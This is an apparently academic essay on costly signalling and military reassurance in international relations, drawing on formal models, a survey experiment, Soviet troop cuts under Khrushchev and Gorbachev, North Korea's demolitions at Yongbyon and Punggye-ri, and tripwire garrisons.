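Mobilizing troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that it also ties hands, because an army that is ready and in position is more likely to win. In Slantchev's account, a public threat lowers the value of backing down, while mobilization raises the value of war. Either can commit a state to fight by making war worth more to it than backing down.

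In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory that a challenger wants. The defender decides how much to spend on troops, the challenger responds, and the defender then gives way or resists. If it resists, the challenger either backs down or attacks. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of the total forces. In one example (numbers multiplied by 100), the territory is worth 60 to the defender and 50 to the challenger, and war costs the defender 20 and the challenger 1, on top of what they spend on troops.

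If the defender knows all this, it spends 37 on troops and the challenger gives up. The defender can't recover the money, so backing down would leave it 37 worse off. Fighting would leave it only about 5 worse off, because its large army would probably hold the territory. The challenger can see that the defender will fight. Yet before mobilizing, the defender would have given up the territory rather than fight for it, even on the best terms it could hope for. The mobilization created the defender's resolve rather than revealing resolve it already had.

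Now suppose the defender does not know how much the challenger wants the territory, and thinks any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Its best choice is to spend 25. That is too little to deter a challenger who values the territory at 50, but enough to make it too expensive for this challenger to raise a force that could make the defender surrender. The challenger raises a smaller force and attacks. By then each side knows that the other will fight, but neither is frightened enough to give way. Across all possible challengers, the chance of war is 19 percent. Those who value the territory at less than 36 do not mobilize, and those who value it at 55 or more mobilize so heavily that the defender concedes. The challengers in between fight with smaller forces than those who win without fighting, so a rival's largest mobilization is not always the one most likely to lead to war.

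Slantchev also finds that leaders sometimes bluff, contrary to Fearon's result. If war would cost the challenger 35 instead of 1, the defender expects less trouble and spends only 7. Any challenger who values the territory at 33 or more then mobilizes, and the defender gives way to all of them, although those with values below 42 would have backed down if it had resisted. About 13 percent of the challengers who mobilize are bluffing. The defender could keep them out by spending about 28 at the start, but it is better off saving the money and sometimes losing to a bluff.

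*Tied hands* may also be less advantageous than Fearon thought when spending on a signal has some military use. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, presents a model in which mobilization can be a better choice than tying hands because the preparations are also useful if deterrence fails. But a signal that improves a state's chances in war is harder to interpret as evidence of its aims, because even a government that mobilizes only out of fear will then find fighting more worthwhile.

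### What people make of a costly threat

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited in December 2017 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. All read that Country X was threatening to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant one kind of cost and one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. People in the reducible-cost group, for example, read that X had incurred the assigned cost and would recover all of it if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to go to war if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were as follows.

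| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made threats more credible only when the costs were reducible. For the other three kinds, threats with a cost of 2 scored slightly lower on credibility than threats with a cost of 0, though chance could explain the differences. Fearon conjectured that small signals would look half-hearted, and a cost of 2 may have looked that way to participants, who knew the scale went up to 10.

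Raising the cost from 0 to 10 added 1.84 points for reducible costs, 0.85 for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands and 0.35 for installments. Quek writes that each kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high. The evidence for installments is thin, though. A threat with a cost of 10 in installments scored significantly higher than one with a cost of 2 (p = 0.040), but not significantly higher than one with no cost (p = 0.147). People may have discounted payments that X had yet to make.

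Comparisons between the rows are risky. A threat with zero cost is the same threat whichever kind of cost is being tested, yet its average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Because Quek assigned people at random, the wording most likely explains this gap. The gap of 1.34 points is also larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for every kind of cost except reducible costs. So the scores of 4.91 and 4.27 do not show that tying hands persuades people more than sinking costs does.

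The wording may also have strengthened the effect of reducible costs, since the description stated outright that X would get something back by going to war. But X had an equally strong reason to fight in the tied-hands version. With a cost of 10, X would be 10 better off in either version if it carried out its threat than if it abandoned it, yet the tied-hands version moved people's ratings much less. Quek suggests that observers find the prospect of recovering money already spent especially vivid, but the experiments did not test this.

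These results are only a rough guide to how governments judge one another. The participants had nothing at stake and were judging two countries without names, histories or armies. Quek deliberately kept the scenario bare to avoid mixing different kinds of cost. A more serious limitation for reassurance is that every scenario involved a threat. Participants had to judge whether a state would follow through, but not whether an aggressor would have made the same sacrifice to gain trust, which an observer of a peaceful gesture must also consider.

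### Why military signals work in real crises

Historical cases involve real stakes, but governments' moves in crises mix several kinds of cost. *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, found that land, naval and air shows of force were equally effective, that larger sunk costs made no difference to how crises ended, and that targets complied more often when the signal included some element of tying hands. *Flying to Fail* (Post 2019) used new data on 210 attempts to make a rival change its behavior and found instead that threats accompanied by air signals were less likely to succeed than threats accompanied by other military signals.

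The later study gives four reasons why sending aircraft might suggest weak resolve. Aircraft put fewer people and less money at risk than ships or ground troops do, commit leaders less politically, are less likely to set off a clash, and do less to change the balance of power. This explanation is plausible, but governments choose which forces to send. If they tend to send aircraft when they care least about a dispute, or when the rival is especially stubborn, air signals would be correlated with failure without causing it.

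In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser (2024) examined which effect of mobilization matters most. They found that mobilizing during a crisis makes threats more effective, probably because it changes the local balance of military power. The political and reputational costs of backing down seem to contribute little. This supports Slantchev's view that mobilization does more than burn money. A rival may therefore give in because it now expects to lose, without learning anything about how much the other side cares.

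Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that the United States has weakened its own threats by lowering the human, political and financial costs of using force. It relies on volunteers, contractors, drones and precision air strikes, and pays for wars by borrowing. A country that can fight this way can make threats without caring much about the outcome, so its threats are poor evidence of resolve. She reports that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward.

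In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser finds its argument stronger than its evidence. The comparison rests on 19 cases, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Three of the Cold War successes are also doubtful. The 1953 nuclear threat to China may never have reached the Chinese. Pfundstein Chamberlain credits the 1970 naval deployment with ending Syria's invasion of Jordan, but breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. Hanoi signed terms after the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, but it had largely accepted them three months earlier. If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, almost the same as the rate after the Cold War.

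Sechser also questions the logic. If force required little sacrifice from the United States, adversaries would have no reason to doubt that it would use force or keep fighting. Sechser thinks they doubt its staying power because defeating them would take a long ground campaign, which would still demand heavy sacrifice. In 2011 President Obama said that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and Qaddafi had good reason to believe him. On this reading, Washington's efforts to spare its soldiers and shield its public are an index in Jervis's sense, because they reveal limits on what it will sacrifice that it does not want adversaries to know.

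### When breaking a promise is costly

Declarations can tie hands too, and a promise that carries a penalty if broken is no longer cheap talk. In 1962, for example, Kennedy's public pledge not to invade Cuba helped make a settlement with the Soviet Union possible. Voters could punish a leader for breaking such a promise, but they can't be relied on to do so, since an attempt to replicate one of the experiments that had found this effect was unsuccessful. Another possible penalty is that foreigners stop believing what the country says.

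Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, looked for this second penalty in an experiment with 1,515 American adults. Participants read a scenario in which China or Japan announces a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Takei told some of them that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace, then asked everyone to rate from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe its future commitments. Learning of the broken commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 for China and by 0.16 for Japan (from 3.07 to 2.91). Since everyone had read about a buildup, the difference came from the broken commitment.

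This is evidence in favor of declarations. A state that promises restraint and then arms loses more credibility than one that arms without having promised anything, and Americans penalized a rival more heavily than an ally. But the penalty was narrow. On other measures, such as whether participants trusted the country's government or wanted their own government to work with it, only three of eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and China fared no worse than Japan. A government has less reason to keep its word if it expects others to keep dealing with it after it breaks a promise. Takei also measured only the damage done by a broken promise. It remains an open question whether the prospect of that damage leads a rival to believe the promise.

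## Giving up the means to attack

A promise of peace doesn't change a state's army. Withdrawing or scrapping the forces needed for an invasion takes away something that an aggressor wants and a defender can largely do without. Engineers who lay bridges so that tanks can cross rivers are one example. A defending army has some use for them in a counterattack, but it already controls the bridges on its own side and can blow them up as it retreats, so an invading army must expect to need replacements. Withdrawing the engineers would therefore seriously set back a government planning an invasion but only slightly inconvenience one that wants only security.

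Such a sacrifice reassures a rival only if four things are true:

- The rival can tell forces suited to attack from forces suited to defense.
- The forces given up would matter in an attack. Retiring worn-out tanks proves little.
- The state has no other forces that could do the same job.
- The rival can see the change, which means knowing what the state had before as well as what it has afterward.

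New weapons can undo the third condition. In the earlier example, a peaceful state lost 4 by disbanding its invasion force and gained 10 from being trusted. An aggressive state would have lost 30 and gained 25, so it refused. Now suppose the aggressive state acquires missiles that can frighten its neighbor into handing over much of what an invasion would have taken. It might then lose only 12 by disbanding the force and still gain 25, so it disbands and keeps the missiles. Since both kinds of state would now disband, disbanding no longer shows the neighbor which kind it faces.

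Missiles might also replace the army as a defense. The peaceful state would then lose less by disbanding it, perhaps 1 instead of 4, but disbanding would still signal peaceful intent. The signal fails when the replacement helps a state get its way by force or threats.

### Glaser's case for reassurance through arms policy

The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued since the 1990s that states can communicate benign motives through their arms policies. Glaser is a realist, meaning he expects states to look after themselves because no higher authority will protect them. He thinks competing for military advantage is often the riskier choice, though many other realists conclude that rivals must do so. Besides feeding the security dilemma, a buildup can convince a rival that the state is "greedy", Glaser's word for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than safety.

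Glaser discusses three policies that could better signal peaceful intent. Under arms control, both sides limit their offensive forces, which a greedy state should be less willing to do because it would lose its chance to expand. Under unilateral defense, a state builds forces that protect it but cannot easily attack, even if offensive forces would have protected it more cheaply. Under unilateral restraint, a state keeps its forces below the level it thinks it needs. Restraint can be convincing because it is dangerous, but that danger also makes it the least attractive option for a cautious government. Arms control and unilateral defense need not make a peaceful state less safe, and Glaser's optimism depends largely on them.

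### Why a convincing concession may be a dangerous one

Montgomery accepts that posture can reveal motives but argues that defensive realists, including Glaser, give an incomplete account of the risks. Most forces that are useful for attack are also useful for defense, so a cut deep enough to reassure a suspicious rival will often leave the state more exposed if the rival turns out to be aggressive.

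Montgomery also rejects the usual view that reassurance is easiest when defense has the advantage. When defending is easier than attacking, even an aggressive state has good reason to buy defensive forces, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions. A peaceful state therefore has to make larger concessions to distinguish itself from an aggressive one.

In the earlier example, a peaceful state gains 10 from being trusted and an aggressive state gains 25. If attacks usually fail, an invasion force is worth less to everyone, and a peaceful state might lose 2 by disbanding it while an aggressive one loses 15. Both would therefore disband it. The peaceful state has to go further to do something an aggressive state would not copy, and once its invasion force is gone, that means cutting its defenses. If attacking is easier than defending, a peaceful state may need the same force to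 survive, because its best protection is to strike first or counterattack. It might then lose 12 by disbanding the force, which is more than the 10 it would gain.

When neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, a peaceful state can exchange offensive forces for defensive ones without becoming weaker, while an aggressive state that did so would give up a real opportunity to attack. Montgomery therefore thinks reassurance is safe only when offense and defense are distinguishable and evenly matched. Governments will seldom be in exactly that position, and may not recognize it when they are.

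A peaceful government may decide that reassurance is worth some extra danger, so this argument is about the risk of reassurance more than whether it is possible. Rosato is more pessimistic in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*. He argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, and he rejects offense-defense theory as an explanation of their behavior.

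### Building trust in small steps

One reply to Montgomery is that a state can prove its good will gradually. In Kydd's model, a frightened state can begin with a gesture small enough to be safe, and in the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version for the Cold War. One superpower would announce a series of modest concessions, carry out each on schedule, and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other did, the next concession would be less dangerous.

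Small steps can add up. Suppose that 90 percent of peaceful states and 60 percent of aggressive ones would take any given step. An observer that initially puts the chance that its rival is peaceful at 0.3 would raise it to 0.39 after seeing one step and to 0.68 after seeing four.

That calculation treats each step as new evidence. An aggressive state that has decided to pose as peaceful for five years will take the later steps for the same reason it took the first, so the observer should learn almost nothing from them. Later steps are informative only if they set an aggressive state back more than the earlier ones did, or if they close off ways of getting around the earlier ones. The Soviet Union made several large troop cuts in five years under Nikita Khrushchev, but they did little to change American opinion of its aims.

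### Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1955 to 1960

The official figures, which begin with 5,763,000 men in 1955, were as follows.

| Announced | Size of cut | Official strength once complete |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | 5,123,000 |
| May 1956 | 1,200,000 | 3,923,000 |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | 3,623,000 |
| January 1960 | 1,200,000 | 2,423,000 |

Together, the four cuts would have removed more than half of the Soviet armed forces. The Soviet Union asked for nothing in return, and it was cutting the forces that Western governments said they feared most. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons quickly in a European war because it did not think it could otherwise stop the Red Army.

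*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses American archives to trace how officials read these cuts. In 1956 they could not tell whether 1.2 million men were leaving or Moscow was correcting an inflated number, because the Soviet Union had never published detailed figures for its forces. Their doubts were reasonable, as Soviet documents released later put authorized strength in 1955 at 4.8 million, almost a million below the official figure. If both numbers count the same kinds of personnel, the armed forces shrank by about 1.2 million between 1955 and the start of 1960, rather than by the 2.14 million announced. Part of the difference reflects cuts made after Stalin's death in 1953, when the forces stood at 5.4 million.

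American officials also doubted that the cut was a sacrifice. President Eisenhower told the National Security Council in May 1956 that the Soviets would only be imitating his own "New Look" policy, which relied on nuclear weapons so that the United States could keep smaller conventional forces. The U.S. Army had already shrunk from 1.5 million men to 1.1 million by 1955. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, thought the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States and faced little threat on the ground, so it could release troops without becoming more vulnerable.

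Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attributed the cut to a labor shortage and the burden of military spending. He also suspected it was meant to encourage neutralism in West Germany, which was about to rearm. A year later he argued that counting soldiers was almost meaningless, because a country with 2.5 million men under arms could have 10 million if it had trained the others and kept weapons for them.

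Some of this suspicion was justified. In March 1956 Khrushchev had told the Danish prime minister that the Soviet Union would prove its peacefulness by cutting its forces, and that Western governments would then find it hard to defend NATO to their publics. Either a peaceful or an aggressive Soviet Union would have welcomed a weaker NATO. That autumn Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and Khrushchev made nuclear threats during the Suez crisis.

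The smaller cut of January 1958 had the same reception. The State Department suggested that Moscow hoped to encourage Western support for slowing defense spending. American diplomats also speculated that more advanced weapons had made some of the troops in East Germany unnecessary, and that Moscow might be claiming credit for withdrawing men it had sent there during the unrest in Poland and Hungary.

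### How Washington read the cut of 1960

The cut Khrushchev announced on 14 January 1960 was as large as the one in 1956 and politically riskier. It would remove 250,000 officers and leave the Soviet Union with fewer than the 2.5 million men an official American study had just recommended as the minimum for the United States. Khrushchev's figure for current strength was about 600,000 lower than the American estimate, but this time analysts reviewing the evidence for the U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* accepted his figure as "substantially correct." Either the earlier cuts had gone further than Washington had noticed, or its starting estimate had been too high.

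Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, understood the speech well. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was relying on missiles as a shield behind which communism could compete with the West, and that this seemed to rule out general war as a deliberate policy. Bowen therefore classifies the 1960 signal as one that Washington read correctly and the 1956 signal as one that it misread. By this standard, a government reads a signal correctly if it recognizes that the other side is trying to reassure it, even if it does not change its view of the other side's aims. American officials did not change theirs in 1960. In April Thomas Gates, by then secretary of defense, wrote that he saw "no fundamental change in the threat" to Berlin.

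Bowen argues that policymakers believe a reassuring move when they think the leader who made it has risked his position at home. In 1960, American officials knew that Khrushchev was taking on his generals, whereas in 1956 they had thought that economic weakness forced him to act. But economic explanations were just as prominent in 1960, which weakens the contrast. The CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* estimated that moving 1.2 million men into civilian work would virtually solve the labor shortage threatening the country's economic plan. It also predicted that total military spending would probably still rise slightly.

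Officials kept returning to the forces Moscow could use in place of the soldiers it was cutting. An estimate in CIA files assigned 83 percent of the cut to the army, whose units the Soviet Union could rebuild fastest. *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council* (Boggs) records Allen Dulles's view that Khrushchev would probably retire old submarines and build nuclear ones, although he had just called submarines less important. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, a CIA study by Gallagher and Southard (1960), begins with the "critical problems" that the rapid growth of Soviet intercontinental missiles posed for intelligence. Over the following year, analysts saw the army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength, but the administration stayed focused on missiles. It had spent years describing the Red Army as the main danger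 to Europe, so bias may also partly explain its lack of interest in the army's reduction. Khrushchev suspended the cut in July 1961, during another crisis over Berlin.

Khrushchev's private reasoning suggests that Washington was right about substitution. *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (Khrushchev, 1959) proposed the cut to the Soviet leadership five weeks before the speech. Khrushchev argued that keeping a huge army as well as nuclear missiles was irrational, and that the reduction would "in no degree damage our defense" while saving money and raising Soviet prestige. If the West kept its large armies, he argued, they would drain Western economies and help the Soviet Union win the economic contest. He also suggested replacing some regular units with part-time militia divisions, based in cities such as Moscow and Kiev, that could assemble at a signal and fly to Germany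 within days.

By this account the Soviet state gave up almost nothing by making the cut, so an aggressive government could have made it too. Yet Khrushchev also told his own colleagues, not a foreign audience, that the Soviet Union did not want war and was not preparing to attack, and he may well have meant it. American officials could have misjudged his intentions and still been right to treat the cut as weak evidence of them.

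Khrushchev's confidence in missiles was premature, since the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles at the time, though it had many of shorter range. But he had already used the prospect of nuclear war as a bargaining tool, most recently after November 1958, when he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. From Washington's point of view, missiles replaced the army as a way to both protect the Soviet Union and put pressure on others.

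### What Gorbachev gave up

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced another unilateral cut, of 500,000 men over two years. It was less than half the size of Khrushchev's in 1960, but Gorbachev was much more specific about what would go. In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, Gorbachev (1988) promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991, and to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units as well. Soviet forces in the three countries would lose 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks, and the remaining divisions would become "unambiguously defensive."

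Accounts of the speech often mix up its figures. The promised cuts of 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft covered the western Soviet Union as well as Eastern Europe, according to an American intelligence memorandum in the collection of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Bowen writes that 240,000 men were to leave Eastern Europe, but the speech promised to withdraw only 50,000.

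The number of tanks is large, especially compared with the small number of men. A status report on the withdrawals, held by the National Security Archive, gives these figures for Soviet forces in Eastern Europe.

| | Before the cuts | To be withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 10,800 | 5,300 | 49% |
| Divisions | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Men | 565,000 | 50,000 | 9% |

Khrushchev had mostly announced cuts in troops, who can serve in any kind of army and whom a government can call up again. Gorbachev was removing about half the tanks within reach of NATO and the units that would have carried them over West Germany's rivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, an analysis from January 1989, calculated that more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions in the region would go, and identified the river-crossing units as forces that NATO saw as especially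 offensive. Without these forces, the Soviet army could still hold Eastern Europe or resist an invasion from the West, but it would need more time to prepare an attack.

American intelligence had not expected such a large cut. Shortly after the speech, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that if his analysts had predicted it a week earlier, people would have called them crazy. They had struggled to get a hearing even for a possible cut of 50,000 or 60,000. Analysts had expected Moscow to keep its main military advantage, its conventional forces, and trade it for Western reductions. The promised cut suggested peaceful aims because it would surrender some of that advantage. Surprise alone would not have been good evidence, since a peaceful Soviet Union might have been equally unlikely to make such a cut.

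### How opinion moved after the speech

The speech quickly impressed even people inclined to distrust it. Eight days later, the conservative Heritage Foundation acknowledged in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* that the cuts could significantly reduce Moscow's ability to launch a surprise attack. But it asked whether the units would come from East Germany, where the most threatening divisions were, and whether Moscow would destroy the 5,000 tanks, store them or move them to the rear. The Los Angeles Times (1988) also asked where the cuts would fall, and pointed out that Western governments would feel pressure to cut their budgets long before any Soviet tanks were withdrawn.

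Soviet officials answered some of these questions over the next three months. They said that the six divisions would leave in full and that all their combat equipment would be destroyed. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that a spokesman for the Soviet general staff promised to let foreign observers and journalists watch the withdrawals. These commitments addressed weaknesses in the earlier cuts by letting a rival check what was leaving and making it hard for the Soviet Union to put the same tanks back into service.

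Gorbachev thought the cuts had worked. In late December he told the Politburo that critics had dismissed his "new thinking" as words because not a single tank had been withdrawn, according to minutes held by the National Security Archive (1988). He said the unilateral reduction had left "a huge impression" and changed how people saw overall Soviet policy. He was not a neutral judge, but scholars including Glaser and Kydd also treat the speech as important reassurance.

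George H. W. Bush's incoming administration was much less impressed. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance and had chosen a peace offensive as the best way to do it. Dulles had made much the same complaint about Khrushchev in 1956. In May, five months after the speech, Bush said Moscow would have to earn a new relationship because promises were never enough.

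Intelligence analysts revised their views sooner, though cautiously. In April 1989 they accepted that Gorbachev was sincere about reform but doubted he could keep it going, and some still thought he was only seeking a rest from competition. In September they judged that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would need longer to prepare an attack after the cuts but would still be able to launch one. A month later, when about half of the promised tanks had left, the National Intelligence Council reported that the withdrawals matched Gorbachev's promises and would significantly reduce the combat power of Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. This supported those in the administration who trusted him, but the analysts also warned that the Soviet Union could end up with a smaller, more modern army.

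According to Bowen, Bush began to change his mind about Soviet aims only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the speech. Bowen concludes that the troop cuts alone were not enough to change American assessments.

### What else had changed by 1988

Soviet missiles had made Khrushchev's cuts easy to discount, but they were a smaller problem for Gorbachev, who had already agreed to destroy some of them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Europe. It also let each side check the other's compliance. The Soviet Union kept its intercontinental missiles, but it could no longer replace tanks in Europe with a new generation of missiles and claim to be disarming there. The treaty also made Soviet tanks more important to NATO.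 Western critics complained that it removed weapons that helped deter an invasion while leaving Soviet conventional superiority intact, and Gorbachev's cuts partly addressed that complaint.

Economic need in both periods makes both sets of cuts harder to interpret. A government that cannot afford its army may reduce it whatever its aims, and an aggressive one may plan to build a stronger one later. Snyder (1988) traced the change in Soviet foreign policy both to the need for economic reform and to the interests of the intelligentsia, Gorbachev's main political supporters. If Snyder was right, the cuts were still some evidence of intent, because a leader whose program and supporters both depend on lower tension has a continuing reason to avoid a confrontation, unlike one who only needs a few years to recover.

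Soviet politics had also changed much more than under Khrushchev. By the time of his speech, Gorbachev had begun withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, loosened censorship and started to reform elections. In it, he said that every country, without exception, had the right to choose its own path. The Heritage Foundation's *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe*, a speech given shortly before new arms talks opened in Vienna, said that the end of the Cold War might be in sight. It cited Soviet internal reform and Moscow's weakening hold on Eastern Europe as well as the promised cuts.

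President Reagan began to see Gorbachev differently around 1987, after several meetings, and in May 1988 he publicly withdrew his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. Because this was before the speech, the cuts could have confirmed his new view but cannot have caused it. Bush's change of mind is also hard to attribute to the cuts, because by the time he reached Malta, communist governments were losing power across Eastern Europe and the Berlin Wall had been open for three weeks.

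Washington probably learned more from that restraint than from the withdrawal of the tanks. Even after the full cut, the Soviet Union would have had more than 500,000 soldiers in Eastern Europe, easily enough to repeat its 1956 invasion of Hungary. Moscow gave up control of the region while it still had the means to keep it. The cuts had shown that Moscow would accept a weaker position against NATO, but they could not show how it would use the remaining troops.

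Montgomery illustrates the difficulty of military reassurance with Khrushchev's and Gorbachev's policies and the Anglo-German naval race. The two Soviet cases fit the argument fairly well. Khrushchev's cuts were safe for the Soviet Union, and Washington discounted them. Gorbachev's were riskier and more persuasive, but even they had to be accompanied by many other concessions. The political scientist William Wohlforth has observed that it took a striking number of unprecedented gestures to reduce American uncertainty about Soviet aims. The gestures did eventually have that effect together, which gives some support to those who favor small steps. Two cases cannot show how much the choice to cut tanks and bridging units contributed, because so many other things were changing at the same time.

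Even Americans who trusted Gorbachev worried about who might replace him. His generals opposed the cuts, which made the cuts more convincing evidence of what he wanted but also made his overthrow seem more likely, and a successor might want something else. Cuts in offensive forces offer some protection against this, because they limit what any successor can do at short notice. With half its forward tanks gone, the Soviet Union would have needed longer to prepare an invasion, and NATO would have had more warning. The amount of protection depended on how quickly a new leader could rebuild what Gorbachev had given up. In a September 1989 directive, Bush called for changes in the Soviet military that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost."

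## Deployments and dismantlement that are hard to reverse

Bush wanted the Soviet changes to be hard to undo because a concession protects a rival only for as long as it would take to reverse. If an army could return to the border in three weeks, withdrawing it protects the rival for only three weeks. This matters even when a leader is sincere, because leaders change their minds and lose power.

Reversibility also affects what a rival can learn from a concession. In the earlier example, an aggressive state kept its invasion force because it would lose 30 by disbanding it and gain only 25 from being trusted. Suppose instead that the state could rebuild the force after a year, losing 12 to the delay and expense. If a year of trust is worth 15, the aggressive state would disband the force and rebuild it a year later. A peaceful state would disband its force too, so the rival would learn nothing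 from the concession.

Four measures help in judging how firmly a move binds the state that makes it:

- *Time to reverse*: how long the state would need to get the capability back.
- *Cost to reverse*: what it would have to spend in money, equipment or political trouble.
- *Visibility*: how soon others would notice that it had started.
- *Other routes*: whether it could get the same capability in another way.

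A rival's warning time depends on how long a state needs to rebuild a force and how soon the work becomes visible. If rebuilding takes six months and satellites would reveal it after two, the rival has four months' warning. That is enough if the rival can call up its reserves in three months, but not if it needs five. Another route to the same capability can make the other three measures irrelevant, as missiles did for Khrushchev's troop cuts.

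Peaceful governments also have reason to prefer reversible moves, because a rival might respond to a concession by arming. A reversible gesture is therefore weak evidence of peaceful aims, but it is not evidence of aggressive ones.

### Two demolitions in North Korea

On 27 June 2008, North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. The tower carried off heat from the reactor, which could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. North Korea had agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to disable the site in return for fuel aid and diplomatic concessions. The United States paid for much of the work, including a reported $2.5 million for the tower. The day before the demolition, President George W. Bush announced that he would lift some trade restrictions and begin removing North Korea from the US list of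 state sponsors of terrorism.

North Korea lost little in exchange. The reactor had been idle since July 2007, and technicians had already stripped out the inside of the cooling tower. American negotiators wanted the site disabled so that restoring it would take about a year, but there was a quicker way to cool the reactor than rebuilding the tower. Two months before the demolition, American intelligence officials had publicly described a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build. It was similar to the one at Yongbyon, but it used river water for cooling and had no tower.

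The talks broke down over how to verify North Korea's account of its nuclear program. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a nuclear device, eleven months after demolishing the tower. It also extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had stayed at Yongbyon. Handing over those rods would have been a much larger sacrifice than destroying the tower. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges for enriching uranium, which gave it a second way to make bombs. In April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images showed steam at the site by the end of August. Engineers had connected the reactor to a pumping station on the river so that it could run without the tower.

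North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 at Punggye-ri, a mountain site in the northeast. On 24 May 2018, less than three weeks before Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore, it set off explosives in three of the site's tunnels, apparently without payment. It invited journalists but no technical experts to watch, so outsiders could not tell how much of the tunnels had collapsed. Kim later told the American secretary of state that inspectors could visit, but no inspection followed.

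A month before the demolition, Kim had announced that North Korea had completed its nuclear weapons and no longer needed the test site. By his own account, he was giving up something of little use, and his engineers kept what they had learned from the six tests. Early in 2022, satellite images showed workers digging a new entrance to one of the tunnels. By June, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported signs that they had reopened it. North Korea did not test a weapon there in the next three years, but it had regained the ability to do so.

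| | Yongbyon cooling tower | Punggye-ri tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reverse | About five months from the announcement of a restart | About three months from the first visible digging |
| Cost to reverse | Low: pipes and a pumping station | Low: a new entrance to an existing tunnel |
| Visibility | High, by satellite | High, by satellite |
| Other routes | River cooling, stored fuel rods, enriched uranium | New tunnels, data from earlier tests |

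Both demolitions did well only on visibility. That was of limited use because foreign governments could watch the repairs but had no good way to stop them.

The demolitions were also poor evidence of intent, because a government determined to keep its nuclear weapons could have carried them out just as easily as one prepared to give them up. North Korea may still have been sincere. The reactor stayed off for six years, and the pause in testing that began in 2017 outlasted the talks with Trump. But the damage at the two sites did little to enforce that restraint, so North Korea had to keep choosing it.

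### Why a small garrison might commit a large country

A country can reverse a troop deployment abroad by bringing the troops home. Most research on such deployments concerns *extended deterrence*, the effort to prevent attacks on an ally. It therefore examines whether posture can prove resolve, not good will, but reversibility poses a similar problem because both the ally and its enemy want to know whether the protector will still be committed when a war begins.

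Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument that even a very small force can commit a government. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) quotes his 1966 discussion of West Berlin, where the Western allies had about 12,000 soldiers, 7,000 of them American. These soldiers could not have stopped the Red Army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there." Political scientists call such a force a *tripwire*. It is too small to change the outcome of a battle, but an attacker cannot avoid killing some of its members.

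Suppose that a protector would lose 30 units of value by letting an ally fall and 50 by fighting for it. The protector would stay out, and an attacker who knew this would have no reason to hold back. Now suppose that the deaths of a garrison would add 25 to the loss from staying out, through public anger and a damaged reputation. The protector would then lose 55 by staying out, so it would fight.

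The 25 is a tied-hands cost, but the protector can avoid it by withdrawing the soldiers before an attack begins. A few thousand troops can leave within weeks at little expense. Leaving is difficult because everyone would see it, and in a crisis both the ally and the enemy would take it as a sign that the protector did not mean to fight.

Treaties seemed easier to escape than troop deployments. Reiter and Poast note that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its alliances after 1945, for example by letting each member decide how much help to give. France had avoided its obligations to Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government would find it harder to explain doing nothing after an enemy killed its soldiers.

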